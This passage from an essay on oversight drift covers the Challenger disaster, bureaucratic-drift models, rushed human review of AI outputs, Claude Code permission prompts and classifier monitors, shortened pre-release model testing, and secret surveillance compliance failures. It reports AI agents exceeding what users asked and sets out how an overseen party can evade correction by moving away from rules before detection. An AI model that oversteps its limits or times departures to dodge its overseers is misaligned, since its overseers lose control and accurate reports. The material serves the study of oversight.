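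Other explanations compete with Vaughan's. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, most social scientists before her book blamed groupthink, because NASA staff were overconfident and the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm. McNollgast summarise a political explanation by Jeffrey Banks. As spending on the shuttle grew, so did the number of contractors and other supporters who wanted it flying soon, and Congress pressed NASA for a quick first launch despite doubts among those running the programme.

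Banks and Vaughan seem to disagree about whether NASA's managers believed the shuttle was safe. Banks says politicians overrode managers who considered it unsafe, while Vaughan says the managers had sincerely come to accept the damage to the seals. Both could be true, since Banks is writing about the decision to declare the shuttle operational and Vaughan about what people got used to afterwards. Vaughan doesn't deny that the schedule mattered. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, lists time pressure among the causes she found, along with groups inside NASA keeping knowledge to themselves and staff explaining away unwelcome test results.

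It is reasonable to worry less about a feared harm when it doesn't occur, and this is perhaps the best objection to the premise. But we can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a short run of successes. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, and all 24 earlier flights had returned. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would be (24/25)^24, or about 38%. Even with a 1 in 10 chance, it would be about 8%. NASA's record was therefore compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. The earlier launches had also all taken place in warmer weather.

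The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that skips a safety test on 24 model updates without an incident. If its next model is much more capable, those updates may be even weaker evidence that skipping the test is safe, just as NASA's launches in warm weather were weak evidence about a launch in the cold.

Normalisation doesn't always produce drift in the strict sense. NASA's managers had some authority to accept known risks before a flight, so part of what happened was open revision in small steps, as at the imaginary AI company that edits its safety framework each month to match what its staff already do.

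### Correction is slow or needs several parties to agree

Even if the overseers notice a departure, they may be unable to reverse it. McCubbins and colleagues used a geometric model to show why. A simpler version, with one dimension and invented numbers, gives the main result.

Suppose a line from 0 to 10 measures how leniently a public agency inspects AI companies, where 0 means it inspects every model and 10 means it inspects none. One legislator's ideal policy is 2 and another's is 6. Each likes a policy less the further it is from her ideal, and a new law needs both their votes. They compromise on a law at 4. The agency that must carry it out would prefer 9.

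If the agency moves its practice to 6, the strict legislator will want to bring it back to 4, but the lenient legislator will block any correction because 6 is exactly what she wanted. The table shows what happens if the agency goes further.

| Where practice stands | New laws that both legislators prefer | Where policy is likely to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 4 |
| 6 | None | 6 |
| 7 | Anything between 5 and 7 | Between 5 and 6 |
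| 9 | Anything between 3 and 9 | Between 3 and 6 |

If the agency sets policy at 7, the lenient legislator will accept any policy less than one point from her ideal, and the strict legislator will accept anything below 7. They won't settle on a policy above 6, because both would prefer a lower one. The agency therefore can't do better than 6, and if it goes to 9, it risks a law at 3, which is stricter than the original. Political scientists call its move from 4 to 6 *bureaucratic drift*. The strict legislator never loses a vote, but she ends up four points from her ideal instead of two.

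In the version by McCubbins and colleagues, the House, the Senate and the president can each block a law. Policy has two dimensions, and the ideal points of the three form a triangle. If the agency's policy stays inside the triangle, at least one of the three will prefer it to the original law, so no correction can pass. If the policy falls outside, all three can agree to change it, but they probably won't restore the original law because the agency's move has changed what each of them will accept. The president's veto gave Congress a similar problem over the war with Iran.

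The argument so far assumes that the legislators notice the agency's move at once. They do worse if there is a delay. Suppose the agency cares equally about each of the next ten years and measures its loss each year by the distance between policy and its ideal of 9. If it stays at 6, it loses 3 points a year, or 30 in total. If it goes straight to 9, it loses nothing until the legislators notice and pass a law at 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and it loses 4.5 points a year after that. If the law passes after one year, the agency's total loss is 40.5, so it should have stayed at 6. If the law passes after four years, the total loss is only 27. The agency gains from going to 9 if detection and correction together take more than about three years and four months.

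An agency that watches the legislature closely could do better still. It could stay at 9 until someone noticed, then retreat to 6 before the vote, so that the lenient legislator would no longer have a reason to support a new law. If nobody noticed for four years, the agency's total loss would be just 18, assuming nobody punished it for the earlier period.

Delay can also change what the legislators want. In discussing the shuttle, McNollgast point out that programmes gain supporters as agencies carry them out. If companies come to rely on lenient inspections and persuade the lenient legislator to move from 6 to 7, the agency can then settle at 7.

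The political scientists Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described a further difficulty in a commentary published alongside the article by McCubbins and colleagues in the *Virginia Law Review*. Legislators might keep an agency faithful by controlling it closely, but after an election other people will hold that control and may want something else. This is called coalitional drift. In the example, if a legislator with an ideal of 8 replaced the lenient one, policy could move as far as 8. Measures to prevent the agency from disobeying may therefore expose the original bargain to later politicians. The new legislators could openly revise the law, or they could leave a disobedient agency alone.

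Some evidence suggests that having more overseers can weaken oversight. Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 executives in 128 federal agencies and bureaus during the 2007–2009 Congress, which was controlled by the party opposing the president. They found that the more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had relative to the White House. This fits the premise that correction is harder when several parties have to agree, although the survey measured influence as reported by executives, not how far practice departs from a text.

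A substantial body of work argues that elected officials can and do control agencies. McNollgast, who lean towards this view themselves, describe several methods. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular purpose, and it may refuse to delegate powers again to a president who has used them in ways it dislikes. The model above leaves out that second threat because it assumes a single round, and McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings could produce more complicated results. Congress can also restrain an agency in advance. In 1977 it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record when making air pollution rules and to explain the basis for its decisions more clearly.

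These methods probably limit how far an agency moves, but they don't guarantee a return to the original law. Control over money is especially strong because an agency generally can't spend unless Congress acts, so Congress can stop it by refusing to act. This may be why Senator Kaine turned to the funding bills after his war powers resolutions failed. Congress doesn't fund AI companies in the same way, and a private company usually carries on if lawmakers can't agree on what to do about it.

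### Departures that improve on the rule

Critics of the whole argument can accept that practice moves away from texts and still deny that this is a problem. Rules are often bad or out of date, and the people doing the work may know better. The political scientists Callander and Krehbiel study policy drift, which Hacker described in American social programmes. According to an abstract of their argument for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, supermajority voting and agency autonomy, though widely criticised, can together reduce this problem. The agency can adjust policy while the legislature is stuck. But in their model legislators delegate this autonomy, so the argument supports writing discretion into a law more than ignoring the law.

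When trade union members work to rule, they follow every instruction exactly and do nothing more, and work slows or stops although nobody has broken a rule. If an organisation depends on shortcuts, a manager who suddenly enforced the whole rule book could cause the same disruption. Perfect compliance may therefore not be realistic, which is a good reason both to expect drift and to amend the rule book.

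The main risk of leaving the text unchanged is that other people may still be relying on it. The commander of the operation in Iraq said he had been told that the Black Hawks stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone partly for safety. The helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and the F-15 pilots' orders didn't list Black Hawks among the aircraft for which they should switch off the anti-jamming mode. The arrangement seemed sensible to those who made it, but it gave no protection because nobody had changed the fighters' procedures to match.

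An improvement in one place can also hide a gap in another. The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to encounter the helicopters. The commander of the whole operation flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron received them, but the F-15 squadron did not.

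### Drift towards strictness

Drift can make oversight stricter than the written rules when people fear blame. In the United States, research ethics boards review studies on human subjects under federal rules that exempt many low-risk surveys and interviews from full review. Critics say that boards have come to demand long consent forms and lengthy reviews even for these studies, because universities fear lawsuits and the loss of federal money. A board will probably be blamed if it approves a study that injures someone, but if it delays a useful study by a year, the patients who would have benefited may never know. Many of these critics are researchers, who bear the burden of the reviews and rarely see the harm that reviews prevent, so they may be overstating the problem.

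The four premises can explain this kind of drift too, if the person applying the rule suffers the consequences of being too lenient and someone else suffers the consequences of being too strict. In the numerical example, an agency that preferred 0 rather than 9 would move practice from 4 to 2, and the strict legislator would block any correction. The model predicts only that practice will move towards what the agency wants.

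The direction of drift in AI oversight should therefore depend on which mistakes get people into trouble. If auditors punish the benefits office only when it pays a fraudulent claim, the clerks might start holding back payments that have already passed a check. If the director complains only about the backlog, the clerks are more likely to sign files without reading them.

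## Speed: human review when there is too little time

Suppose software at a bank raises 1,200 alerts a day about suspicious payments, and a rule requires a person to check each one. Three reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 72 seconds per alert. If the bank extends the software to more accounts and the number of alerts triples, the same three people have 24 seconds per alert.

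If a proper check takes three minutes, three reviewers can complete 480 a day, and 1,200 alerts would need eight reviewers. The bank could hire more people, let payments wait, or amend the rule so that reviewers check only a sample. Each option needs a management decision and has a drawback that somebody will notice. If the reviewers just spend less time on each alert, the records still show a completed check for every one, so practice will probably drift that way if nobody makes a decision.

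A hurried check may still be worth doing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts, each with a planted error, and could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points, and each later one added eight or nine on average. Human reviewers may not follow the same curve, but it suggests that they would miss a few more errors with each lookup they drop, and many more when they drop the last one.

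Many organisations depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems built on AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as running code or sending messages. In 74% of them, people did most of the evaluation. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,200 cases a day, the first system needs about 115 more reviews a day, so an office that knows only a system's accuracy could easily hire too few reviewers.

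### What policies ask of reviewers

Concern about such rules predates AI agents. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021, revised through 2022). Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some tell officials they may overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

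If Green is right that people could never do the job, the problem is mainly under-implementation, since practice falls short from the first day. Lack of time can widen the gap. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2025) quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Policymakers in the United States seem to be doing the opposite. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming their default safeguard for AI in government.

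The best-known reason reviewers fail is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Explaining the advice may not help much. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

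### Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. An AI coding agent wrote the code, and the participants had to decide when it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and had a "silent defect" in the other two, where it passed the checks but violated one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

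Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it across both rounds, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor couldn't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

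Time spent was a better guide to whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code after finding the problem, so the figures don't prove that slower review would have caught more. But a reviewer who needed 10.8 minutes per item could finish only about 44 in an eight-hour day.

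Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds more generally, a reviewer's alertness after an incident may fade after only a little uneventful work.

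The number of requests can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

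Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they said yes two thirds of the time. However, no real money or data was at stake, and some people may have welcomed the extra help. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach.

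Human review sometimes works well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent that browsed the web were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. The assistant cited passages from the case file, and reviewers who used it were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. Reviewers can be both faster and more accurate if software finds the evidence and leaves them to judge it. The programmers had a harder job because they had to work out for themselves where the agent might have gone wrong.

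### Approval rates and planted errors

Most organisations don't run experiments on their reviewers. They do know how often reviewers approve outputs, but, as with the benefits clerks, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well they review when the system is usually right. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 980, one who catches half of the errors approves 990, and one who checks nothing approves all 1,000.

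A supervisor can tell these cases apart by planting errors in the queue, for example 50 outputs that she knows are wrong. The perfect reviewer rejects all 50, the reviewer who approves everything rejects none, and the reviewer who catches half rejects about 25. If she repeats the test every few months, she can see whether the catch rate is falling.

The planted errors should resemble real ones, and reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them as plants. Somebody has to remove any that reviewers miss before they do harm. The supervisor must also count how many good outputs each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the planted errors. Scores also vary by chance. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will usually score between 18 and 32 out of 50, so a drop from 27 to 23 means little.

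Anthropic ran a large version of this test with its coding agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its standard manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

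Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and suggests that many click by reflex. The 97% alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% of commands deserved a refusal. The planted commands are much stronger evidence, although Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points, not from following the same people as they tired.

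The automatic check, a separate AI classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human reviewers blocked only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943, so these particular reviewers added almost nothing to the classifier.

Careful human review might catch much that an automatic classifier misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of its classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic conceded that switching to automatic review is arguably a step backwards for people who already approve every action carefully, and it advised against relying on the classifier alone for high-stakes infrastructure.

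### Whether automatic approval is drift

Users were already moving away from manual approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns take less than about 45 seconds.

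Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because nobody can sensibly approve hundreds of steps one by one. The change would also make better use of the reviewer's time. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan have probably read it, even if they may be rejecting it as a matter of taste.

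However, the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A user like this might interrupt often after coming back to a disappointing result, without having seen any of the steps that led to it.

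Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm. A more direct test would be to plant dangerous actions in the sessions of experienced users who approve everything automatically, and count how many they interrupt in time.

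Whether any of this is drift depends on who may change the rule. A programmer working on her own computer may choose the setting, so when she turns on automatic approval, she openly revises her own arrangement. Anthropic's change of default on 14 August was also an open revision, announced a week in advance. But if a company's security policy requires engineers to approve every command, and they turn the requests off because they are tired of them, that is drift, because engineers can't usually amend the policy. Anthropic writes that the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks. Across all users, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

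Oversight can also drift when no settings change. If a user reads each request in the first week but approves them unread by the tenth, the logs still show a person approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, draws on earlier research to make the general point that a permission prompt doesn't ensure that people understand what they approve. For routine commands, automatic review with human attention to plans is probably safer than approving requests unread, and an organisation that adopted it openly would have a rule that people can follow.

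### Loss of skill

Reviewers with plenty of time may still miss errors if they no longer know the work well enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that reviewers will lose this expertise as AI improves, because people give it more of the tasks on which they used to practise. Reviewers then become less able to judge the rare cases the AI gets wrong. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

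Some evidence supports the assumption that expertise helps. In the programming experiment, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no apparent difference, so programming experience seems to help reviewers more than experience delegating to agents.

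Expertise may also fade. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported "getting rusty" at coding. Better evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

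A reviewer who has lost skill can follow a rule exactly, spending as long on each file as she always did, and still catch fewer errors. An office could detect this by planting errors in her files, but not by logging her hours. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. This practice also takes time, and an office that already has too few reviewers may find it the easiest thing to cut.

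### Shorter tests before release

The same pressure affects the people who test AI models before release. In April 2025 METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). It expected more effort to reveal higher performance. A short test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one.

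The *Financial Times* reported in the same month that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. A fixed set of automated tests is most likely to miss the abilities that take testers longest to uncover, though OpenAI's answer could be true and a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. In 2026, SecureBio had five business days with Astra, a quarter of the time suggested in the AEF-1 standard.

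None of this is clearly drift in the strict sense, because few texts specify how long a test must last. If a company promises in its safety framework to evaluate a model before release, it can shorten the test from ten weeks to one to meet a deadline without breaking that promise. The Decoder also quotes METR's caution that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Even a long test period would leave problems for people to catch once the model is in use.

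### Meta's risk reviews

Meta planned to go further, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in May 2025. It intended to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and societal risks of new products and features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision. Until then, human reviewers had done most of these assessments, and a team couldn't launch a feature without their approval.

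Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. If the sorting is accurate, this might improve oversight by giving reviewers ten times as long for each remaining case. A team that had spent 30 minutes on each of 100 reviews could spend five hours on each of the remaining ten. But the sorting depends on what product teams write in the questionnaire, and they are the operators who want to launch. They may describe a risky feature as routine because they haven't recognised the risk.

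The company was entitled to change its own process, so this was an open revision, at least where no outside obligation required a human reviewer. Its quality would depend on how well the system handles the cases that people no longer see. Meta could check this by having experts review a random sample of the automatic approvals, or by submitting questionnaires for features it knows to be harmful and counting how many the system passes.

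### Review times for military targets

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system Israel used in the war in Gaza. According to six Israeli intelligence officers, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said reviewers often checked only that the person was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. If so, checking their sex could have caught almost none of these mistakes.

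The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the army described its rules correctly and the officers described their work correctly, that work differed widely from what the rules required.

Whether the gap was drift is less clear. The officers said the army approved broad use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand. If the commander who approved this had the authority to relax the checks, it was an open revision inside the army, although the public could not see it. If he did not, or if officers were supposed to keep examining every name and gradually stopped, it was drift.

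Later reporting covers how much the army used AI more than how long people spent on each decision, so it helps little with this question. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after October 2023. The army again said that analysts and senior officers examined targets independently. A rise in volume makes less thorough review more likely if the number of officers stays about the same, as at the bank with three reviewers. To show that review became less thorough, investigators would need the time spent per target on at least two dates and the rule in force on each date.

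## Secrecy: rules applied where outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't get those figures for Lavender, because the army controls both the records of its reviews and the rules for them. Secrecy like this often has a good reason, but it makes departures from the written rules harder to catch, because the people who would normally notice them no longer can. A claimant whose benefits stop will complain, but someone whose phone records an agency has secretly searched doesn't know there is anything to complain about. People also can't dispute an operator's reading of a rule if they never hear it. Senator Kaine could dispute Hegseth's reading of the 60-day clock only because he heard it.

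An overseer with a security clearance can make up for some of the missing outside scrutiny, but she may still depend on what the operator tells her. The best-documented example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret. Its work is well documented because the government later declassified many of its orders and filings.

### The phone records order of 2006

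The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's requests for national security surveillance, normally with only the government's lawyers present. On 24 May 2006 it ordered certain phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) all their call records every day. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all concerned people nobody was investigating. The court accepted this because the government promised strict limits on what analysts could do with the records.

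The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order* (2006) allowed analysts to search the archive only with a phone number they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" was linked to particular terrorist groups. One of seven officials had to approve each search, and NSA lawyers had to review any search that started from an American's number. Software had to log who searched, when and for what. The Justice Department had to examine a sample of the justifications at least every 90 days, and the NSA's inspector general, general counsel and compliance office had to review the programme periodically. The order expired after about three months, and any application to renew it had to include a report on how the NSA had applied the procedures.

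On paper this was stricter than most of the AI arrangements described earlier. There were several overseers, a permanent record and an expiry date.

### What the NSA did with the records

The day after the court issued its order, NSA officials asked the agency's lawyers to approve draft procedures for carrying it out, and the lawyers agreed. Under these procedures, software compared each day's incoming phone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts, and notified the analysts of any match. Most numbers on the list had never met the court's standard. In January 2009, officials had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%.

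The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains why the lawyers thought the rule didn't cover incoming records. The order restricted access to "archived data", which at the NSA normally meant data already stored in the analysts' database. A match with an unapproved number only indicated that the number might deserve a closer look, and analysts still had to establish suspicion before tracing its contacts through the archive.

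This reading has some basis in the wording, but it would have let the NSA search any records it liked before storing them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) said the reading "strains credulity". The judge wrote that it would make the suspicion requirement "merely optional", because the agency decided when and where to store the records.

The court took more than two and a half years to learn of this reading, because the NSA's reports described a different practice. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted a report stating that the numbers on the alert list met the court's conditions. He asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it, and the NSA repeated the description in every later report up to December 2008. The totals were also wrong, because they came from a different list. The NSA later explained that the people who checked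 the draft had understood its terms differently, and that no one fully understood the whole system.

The error was discovered almost as soon as someone from another department heard how the alert list worked. Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 and emailed the same day to ask whether they had understood it correctly. The department notified the court six days later. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the judge wanted to know why none of the bodies required to review the programme had found the problem earlier. One of those bodies was the general counsel's office, whose lawyers had approved the procedures.

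Analysts had broken the rule in other ways too. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising they were doing so. The NSA retrained them and changed the software to make analysts switch on access deliberately. Even so, two analysts used another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. On 17 February the government told the court that no further action was needed. The next day NSA staff discovered that a second automated tool had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

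### Whether the phone records case was drift

On 2 March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often and so systematically that they had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA go on collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the government got the court's permission for each phone number or there was an imminent threat to someone's life.

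By the three tests for drift, this was mostly under-implementation. The text of the suspicion requirement stayed the same, although the court used its authority to amend other parts of the order, for instance to add terrorist groups. The NSA officials and lawyers who decided to use unapproved numbers couldn't amend the order. But practice fell short of the text from the beginning, rather than moving away from it over time. We know this only because the procedures of May 2006 survive. An investigator who had only the 2009 alert list might have guessed that the NSA obeyed the rule at first and gradually stopped.

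The gap did grow in one respect. At first the software hid the American number in its alerts to analysts. In January 2008 the NSA began showing the number to help analysts decide which alerts to work on first. They could then see Americans' numbers even when an alert came from a match with an unapproved number. Otherwise, the case is better evidence that secrecy prolongs a gap than that it widens one.

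The government has a reasonable defence. *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013), which reproduces a statement by the Director of National Intelligence, attributes the false descriptions to gaps in understanding and notes that the government's own oversight processes uncovered the violations. The NSA also reviewed all 275 reports it had sent out based on its searches of the archive, and found none that came from tracing the contacts of an unapproved number. Complexity may explain more than secrecy does. If nobody at the NSA fully understood the system, the agency might have misdescribed it in open court as well.

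In open court, a lawyer for a phone customer could have asked in the first month what "archived" meant. Walton acknowledged that his court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". The public couldn't read his order until more than four years after he signed it. ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013) gives the release date as 10 September 2013.

Walton's restrictions led to repairs. Between March and September 2009 the government submitted numbers to the court, which approved them all. The NSA reviewed its whole system and created the post of Director of Compliance, and the court lifted the restrictions on 3 September. That month the NSA told the court about several more cases of mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid 2014).

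### FBI searches under Section 702

A longer attempt to repair secret oversight involves Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant and compel American companies to help. If a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the government stores that email too, and the FBI can later search the database for the Ohio resident's messages without a warrant. The FBI's rules allow such a search only if it is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

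The FBI often broke these rules. According to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a surveillance court opinion from April 2022, published a year later, recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. Agents had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 riot and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to search Section 702 data. Until then the system had included that data by default, so agents could search it without meaning to, much as the 31 NSA analysts had. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The intelligence director's annual transparency reports show recorded FBI searches for Americans falling from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024.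 One investigation into cyberattacks accounted for a large part of the first figure, so the underlying fall was less steep, but still very large.

Congress then made 56 changes to the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*. Among other things, agents now had to get approval for searches about Americans, justify them in writing and record them. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of searches complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. This suggests that oversight can improve even while the searches stay secret. The court kept reporting violations, the government published some of its opinions after a delay, and Congress had to vote every few years to renew the programme.

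But in March 2026 the court found a problem that the compliance figures may have missed. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises what *Wired* and the *New York Times* reported about the still-secret ruling. Analysts had been running broad searches, then filtering the results down to one American's messages without the sign-off, justification or record that the law requires. The court held that this amounted to searching for that person and ordered the government to rebuild the filters, but it approved another year of collection. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

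Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that agencies' uses of filters escaped audits and the annual count because the agencies didn't log them as searches. If he is right, a high compliance rate could be accurate for logged searches and still mislead. Suppose the FBI logs 5,000 searches and 50 break the rules, for a compliance rate of 99%. If agents also ran 5,000 filtered searches without logging them, and each of those counts as a violation, the true rate is 49.5%. The number of filtered searches isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in reported searches since 2021 is genuine.

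As with "archived data", an agency could avoid a safeguard by defining an activity as something the safeguard didn't cover. This was drift only if the agencies started using the filters after the 2024 rules took effect. Otherwise it was under-implementation. The ruling might show which it was, but the government missed the 13 September deadline for publishing it or a summary of its legal conclusions, which is a breach regardless of what the ruling contains. By the end of October the government had still released nothing, and Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff had demanded an explanation.

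Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after House Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting Director of National Intelligence. Collection continues lawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the government may keep operating under the court's orders for up to a year after they were issued, and the current orders run until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in late November Senator Mark Warner thought renewal this year would have to be part of a larger bill. Reformers objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

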